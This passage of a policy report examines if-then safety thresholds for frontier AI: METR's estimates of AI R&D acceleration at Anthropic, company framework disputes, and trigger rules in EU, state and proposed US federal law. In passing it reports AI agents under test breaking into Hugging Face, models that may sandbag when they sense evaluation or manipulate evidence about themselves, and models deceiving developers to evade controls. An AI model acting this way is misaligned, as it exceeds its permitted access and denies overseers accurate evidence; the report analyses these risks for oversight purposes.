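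METR used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Its central estimate was that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The table's last column applies each estimate to Anthropic's example of a normal year with ninefold growth. This column only gives a sense of scale, because METR measured test scores, not computing power.

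| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Yearly increase in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, across different ways of analysing the data | 1.1 | 11-fold |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2.0 | 81-fold |
| Highest, across different ways of analysing the data | 2.9 | About 585-fold |

Given these figures, nobody could show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Bot Mutiny gives the central estimate a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The lower figure for all developers could mean that the tests had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. It could also mean that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

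The baseline is uncertain too. Anthropic's definition requires a baseline period without significant help from AI, but the company's researchers were already using AI to write code by 2025. If AI had already begun to speed up their work, METR's baseline was too high and its estimate of the acceleration was too low.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is running at 1.9 times its earlier pace, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Lorica notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to more complex work.

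In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it regards as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not on the review team, went further, saying that from the team's findings and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as though the company had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

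Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since a report meant to warn of a race could speed it up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where the evidence was hardest to interpret, including in the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which was Mowshowitz's main concern.

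#### Three filings in sixteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A company that does this must file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors can sue if the statement is misleading. These rules give a company a stronger reason to be candid than a voluntary policy does.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that one week later the company added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The company cited its own estimates and its expectations for future models. METR published its assessment on 5 November. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations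 for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Because the definition uses the word "expect", it worked as a leading indicator should. If Anthropic had required an observed doubling, it could have pointed to the central estimate of 1.9 and waited several more months for data while its models kept improving at nearly twice the old pace.

The share sale makes the company's motives harder to judge. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. Some investors would see faster progress as a reason to buy and others would see a risk of regulation or delay, so it is hard to say how the sale influenced the finding. Lawyers worried about omitting a known risk had a clear reason to include it in the filing.

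#### What followed from the declaration

The declaration has few automatic consequences. Under the policy, meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to delay only if it also has strong evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, or that they are all containing the risk. Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models that month.

The firmest consequence is that any heavily redacted risk report covering a model past the threshold must go to at least one outside expert, who receives a version with almost nothing removed. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they must also judge whether its redactions were justified. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Before November, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded such a review, but Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the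 August report.

The wording may still leave a gap. The review is required when Anthropic concludes that a *model* crosses the threshold, but the declaration of 10 November was based on expectations about future models and on the company's overall pace. Anthropic could argue that none of its current models has crossed the threshold and that the requirement begins with the next one. A sentence stating that a declaration based on expectations applies to every model in use would close the gap.

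A company could also respond to a crossed threshold by redefining the threshold. Anthropic had already changed this definition twice in 2026, but it kept the July version through the declaration. Its next revision will be a better test of whether it responds this way, because the company now knows the threshold applies to it.

### Why abilities are becoming harder to measure

The uncertainty in these cases comes partly from the tests. Once a model gets almost everything right on a test, its score can barely rise even if its abilities keep improving, so the test no longer measures how it compares with other models.

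METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to The Decoder, Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, was the first to score above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements too unreliable for precise comparisons. METR's tests could still have identified a much more capable model, but they could not accurately measure the gap between two strong models, which a threshold defined as a doubling requires.

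Longer tasks would extend the range, but testers have to find out how long people take to do them. Suppose a tester wants thirty new tasks that each take a working week, and has three experts attempt each one. The experts would work 90 weeks in total before anyone tested a model. If models double their time horizon within a few months, the new tasks may be too easy soon after they are ready. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present this as a general problem for the abilities that matter in AI research, which are growing quickly while getting harder to measure.

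Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its analysis that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that deliberately underperformed could appear to be below a threshold it had passed. The problem will grow as companies use AI to assess AI. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's own argument about misalignment. Anthropic recommends that, once research is automated, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

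Finally, outsiders usually test only public models, while companies use stronger ones internally. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration much harder to deny. It also raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the old rate, the figure in one of Anthropic's own publications that autumn, to METR's 1.9 times. An evaluator without access to the company might therefore have concluded that the threshold clearly had not been met.

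Better tests can narrow these gaps but are unlikely to close them, so the rule for doubtful cases matters more than the exact position of the threshold. A company can require safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the threshold, as Anthropic did in biology, or adopt cheap measures on weak evidence, as Dutch flood planners do.

### Disputes at other companies

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul pledge to be open about its testing. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute. The pledge set no deadline for publication, so both sides could defend their reading.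 But in the weeks before Google published the documentation, the public was already using the model and could not judge the tests.

The case against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is clearer. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final one within three months, but missed that deadline. In July it released its most capable model, Grok 4, without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published its final framework and an account of the tests in August, though the framework and tests should have guided the July release.

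In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as reaching the High level in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of going ahead without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires at that level before wide internal use. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law.

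The framework's drafters may well have intended OpenAI's reading, since a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity to cause harm unnoticed. But OpenAI offered this explanation when it released the first model the sentence applied to. The Fish and Wildlife Service explained its limit on trapped lynx in the same way. The judge found that explanation reasonable but still ordered the Service to rewrite the rule, while nobody had the authority to order OpenAI to rewrite its framework.

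### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". METR carried out a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

The clearest consequence for OpenAI's framework was a planned rewrite, which the company announced in August. A rewrite can change what OpenAI must do after future findings, but it is not the kind of protective measure that the framework attaches to a threshold.

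The 2025 framework was poorly suited to an event like this because its thresholds describe abilities. A break-in counts only if OpenAI decides it is evidence that a model has reached a threshold or that a safeguard has failed. Yet the incident was in some ways better evidence than a test score. It showed what agents working together did against a real company's defences, and it exposed a failure to contain a test, which no measure of a single model's skill would have revealed.

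The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses both performance indicators and faults found by its inspectors, so that it does not rely on one kind of evidence. An AI company could likewise add incidents to its list of triggers. For example, any unauthorised access to an outside system could suspend all similar tests until an independent investigator had reported on the cause. Such a trigger would take effect only after something had gone wrong, but it would not depend on estimates of the model's capabilities.

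## Trigger rules in AI law and proposals

A government can order an AI developer to do what the developer has only promised in its own safety framework. So far, lawmakers have used this power mainly to impose duties based on how much computing goes into a model, and those duties usually apply automatically. When someone finds that a particular model is dangerous, most of the laws and bills of 2026 allow officials to act but don't require them to.

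### Counting operations

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. A company that ran 20,000 chips for 100 days, with each chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, or a 7 followed by 25 zeros. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act but below the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws.

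Training compute is more convenient than most indicators. A developer has to reserve its chips in advance, so it knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use. Regulators can check the figure against chip purchases and electricity use, and nobody has to agree on a test of danger first.

Compute is only a stand-in for ability, and the link between the two is weakening. If training efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below even the European threshold. They can also improve a model without adding much to the operation count, by letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers or by training a small model on a large one's answers.

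Prices have fallen even faster. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within eighteen months. These are the costs of using models, so they provide little direct evidence about training compute. But they suggest how soon an ability that once required the largest models becomes available in cheap ones.

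A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more unremarkable models as chips improve, and misses models with abilities that once looked alarming. Lowering it would cover more of the second group, but also more of the first. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that need closer examination, not to choose safeguards. This seems the best use for it, as long as new dangers keep appearing first in the models of the developers that spend the most.

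### Two steps in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, without an official having to make a finding first. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

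The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, though the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can change the threshold too, and the Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. California's law is harder to update because a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, once a year from 2027.

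Compute determines who has these duties. The main text on what a developer must do when a model becomes more dangerous is the Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies may sign as a way of complying with the Act. For each systemic risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the current model has not reached, and the signatory must estimate when a model will reach it. The signatory also decides which risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin, and may continue with development or release only if its model meets that standard.

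The company still sets the threshold and makes the finding, but an outside authority can now check both. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may require the developer to reduce the risk. It may also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Act doesn't require the Commission to do any of these things, whatever an evaluation finds.

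### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the company has chosen for considering a model capable of causing a catastrophe. The company can change these thresholds if it publishes the new version of the framework and its reasons within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

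The law also has a trigger that the company does not write. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights that leads to injury, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar duties and a 72-hour deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that under both laws, a risk is catastrophic only if the harm would come from a single incident. A long series of smaller AI-assisted crimes would not count, however large the total harm.

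Both states considered a stronger rule. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments removed the ban. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing or using such models and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers, according to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's paper on the later SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

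The remaining duty is for developers to follow their own frameworks. This has some value, because a company that quietly ignores its framework now breaks the law. But the law can't make a vague commitment precise. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a prosecutor would have had to prove that OpenAI's reading of its own ambiguous sentence was wrong. A developer that expects to end up in court therefore has a reason to write less definite thresholds.

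### What Washington would compel

US federal rules are mostly voluntary or still in draft. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of advanced models' cybersecurity risks (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). By October the reviews had grown into something closer to a licensing system. The administration had not published the framework behind it, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers among the open questions. A secret threshold may still restrain a company that has seen it, but outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it consistently.

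Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. The task force that carries it out has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) names the six companies involved as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and reports that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. Both deadlines are calendar dates and do not depend on how a model behaves.

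Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Evidence | Who makes the finding | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Signs of an imminent catastrophic risk | A private verifier refers the case; the Secretary of Commerce decides | The Secretary *may* suspend or restrict the model |
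| MONITOR Act | Assessment before release, with independent verifiers | The new regulator | The developer may not release the model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Tests by government evaluators placed inside companies | The government | Models must meet federal standards; the Secretary *may* block a release |

#### FRONTIER

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as a company's revenue and spending on AI grow. Obernolte's office presents this as a way to spare smaller innovators (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

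Each of these companies must hire a licensed private verifier. Under the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), if the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it "shall" refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary "may" then issue an emergency order but is not required to.

The bill sets much firmer rules for ending an order than for issuing one. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal requires a new finding. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met its conditions, and must justify it if the developer asks for a hearing. These are reasonable protections against an official who wants to punish a company, but they also mean that the model goes back into use if the government does nothing. Inaction similarly left Red No. 3 on the market in food.

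The verifier's own incentives point the same way. The developer hires the verifier, which can't be held liable for a catastrophe it failed to foresee unless someone proves wilful misconduct, so it could lose a client more easily than a lawsuit. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry, which suggests its drafters saw this danger.

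The word "imminent" also delays action. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines the risk by a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report some warning signs much earlier, such as a model that deceives them to get around their controls. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. But the government can still act only on large events, so the early indicators would trigger no protective measures, as in banking before 2008.

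The July version lets the new regulator raise the compute threshold by rule but mentions no power to lower it. Raising the threshold would remove unremarkable models from the law's reach as chips improve, but it would do nothing about capable models trained with less compute. Over time, missing those capable models may matter more than covering unremarkable ones.

By December Trahan had revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The July version would have stopped states from adding new duties of the same kind. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version leaves stronger state laws alone but still sets no binding federal safety standards.

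#### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as drug makers must for new medicines. If the regulator were slow or undecided, the model would stay off the market, even if nobody had found it dangerous. Of the three, this Act comes closest to making protection the default.

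But a licence to release doesn't address harm that a model can cause before release. In July, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems. FRONTIER's emergency orders extend to a developer's internal use of a model, and under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would test models before internal deployment too.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described its emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The later draft goes well beyond emergencies. Government-set standards would bind every covered model, so failing one would be a breach whether or not the Secretary chose to block the release. The Center for AI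 Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would not require CAISI to do so at any particular point.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the emergency power would take effect almost immediately. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it would grow 27-fold in those 18 months. At twice that exponential rate, or 81-fold a year, it would grow 729-fold.

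None of the three is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version of FRONTIER as pending in committee, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Proposals for stronger triggers

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, proposed policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Legislators would set these policies in advance, as Congress did for failing banks. Requirements would be strict if AI advanced quickly and would relax if progress slowed. The paper also recommended that governments be ready to license the most capable systems, halt their development in response to worrying abilities, and require security that could withstand state hackers.

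The proposal doesn't say who decides when a milestone has been reached, and companies would pressure whoever makes that decision. It also needs milestones that somebody can still measure in a few years.

Anthropic's "regulatory ladder" rests on a similar idea. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the company published a framework in June under which the government would test models and could block or reverse the deployment of those that failed, much as aviation regulators do. Four months later *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. A company that helps design such rules can also influence where the first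 trigger is set.

In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a treaty under which the United States, China and other signatories would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when that point had been reached. Developers could continue if they showed that the risk of losing control was below a threshold such as 0.002 per cent a year. Critics asked how countries would verify each other's compliance, and whether anyone who had raced to that point would stop. No current method can estimate such a risk with anything close to that precision.

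#### The adaptive sandbox

The economic model in *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) gives a reason to prefer hard limits to taxes or liability. In the model, a firm develops a technology that may turn out to be harmful, and development can't be undone. The firm learns more than the regulator as it goes along and is more willing to take risks. The proposed solution is an *adaptive sandbox*, in which the regulator limits how far the firm may go, adds no tax below that limit, and moves the limit as its own evidence improves or worsens.

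Below the limit, the firm can use what it knows to decide whether to stop. If it learns something bad enough to make it stop, a more cautious regulator with the same information would have stopped too. A tax would distort the firm's decision. At the limit, the firm must stop regardless of what it believes, which protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism".

Suppose a firm will continue as long as it is at least 80 per cent sure that its technology is safe, while the regulator wants to be 95 per cent sure. Both start out 80 per cent sure. If the technology is harmful, each stage of development has a one in four chance of revealing the harm. After three stages with no sign of harm, the firm can be 90 per cent sure, so it continues. The regulator would still stop, and by its own standard it would be right, because a harmful technology would pass three stages undetected 42 per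 cent of the time. Each stage without signs of harm makes the firm more confident, but too slowly to justify the risk it is taking.

This answers developers who argue that releasing AI models gradually makes them safe because everyone learns along the way. In the model, a little learning can leave society worse off than none. The result is harder to apply to AI because the regulator has to observe how far the technology has advanced and be able to enforce the limit, and AI companies and their evaluators have struggled to measure that progress. The bounds on capability growth in the SAFE AI draft are the nearest legal equivalent so far.

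### Too early or too late

Many people who accept if-then rules in principle think it is too soon to put specific ones into law. During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, an article in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued that nobody yet knew which capabilities to look for, how to test for them or how to respond. It concluded that governments should make companies write commitments and keep them, without dictating the content. California and New York have since taken roughly this approach.

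Events in 2026 weaken the argument. Anthropic loosened its commitments, OpenAI began rewriting its framework after an incident, and the state laws prevented neither. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory standards, and cited loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Legislators can provide for mandatory standards by fixing in law who decides on the thresholds, by what date and what happens if nobody does, and leaving the thresholds themselves to an agency.

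Khan also sees a danger in letting an agency keep updating its own standards, because it is always open to influence from the most technically capable company it deals with. Public consultation and written reasons reduce that risk but slow each revision. She warns Congress against overriding state laws before the federal tests exist, which would leave a period with neither in force. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so they avoid the worst version of this problem.

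The lack of good tests is a harder objection. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the necessary tests don't exist and that nobody can say when a model has been tested enough to count as safe. It proposes a market of licensed verifiers to attract money to the science of measurement. Khan likewise finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's contribution to its own development, although OpenAI's proposed federal framework relies on both. That framework would require the government to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline.

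Weak tests matter most under rules that require proof of danger before restricting a model, because an inconclusive result then leaves the model in use. They matter less under a rule like MONITOR's, which keeps a model off the market until somebody approves it. But under such a rule, a regulator without good tests will either hold back useful models for long periods or approve models on thin evidence, giving them an official endorsement that the evidence doesn't justify.

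Opponents also warn that strict rules will drive companies abroad. The EU addresses this by applying its duties to anyone who offers a model in its market, wherever they trained it. A company could escape only by giving up European customers, and few would do that over a reporting duty. The objection is stronger against limits on training or internal research, because a developer could do that work in another country and sell only the results. This is the strongest argument for a treaty backed by trade restrictions like those of the Montreal Protocol.

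Delay also carries risks. Even in vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. The article in Transformer estimated that legislation might take another 24 months if work began only after a model had crossed a tripwire. Adding the SAFE AI draft's 18 months would bring the lead time to three and a half years. If a law with the same measures had already been passed, to take effect upon a finding, the lead time would be only as long as it took to make the finding.
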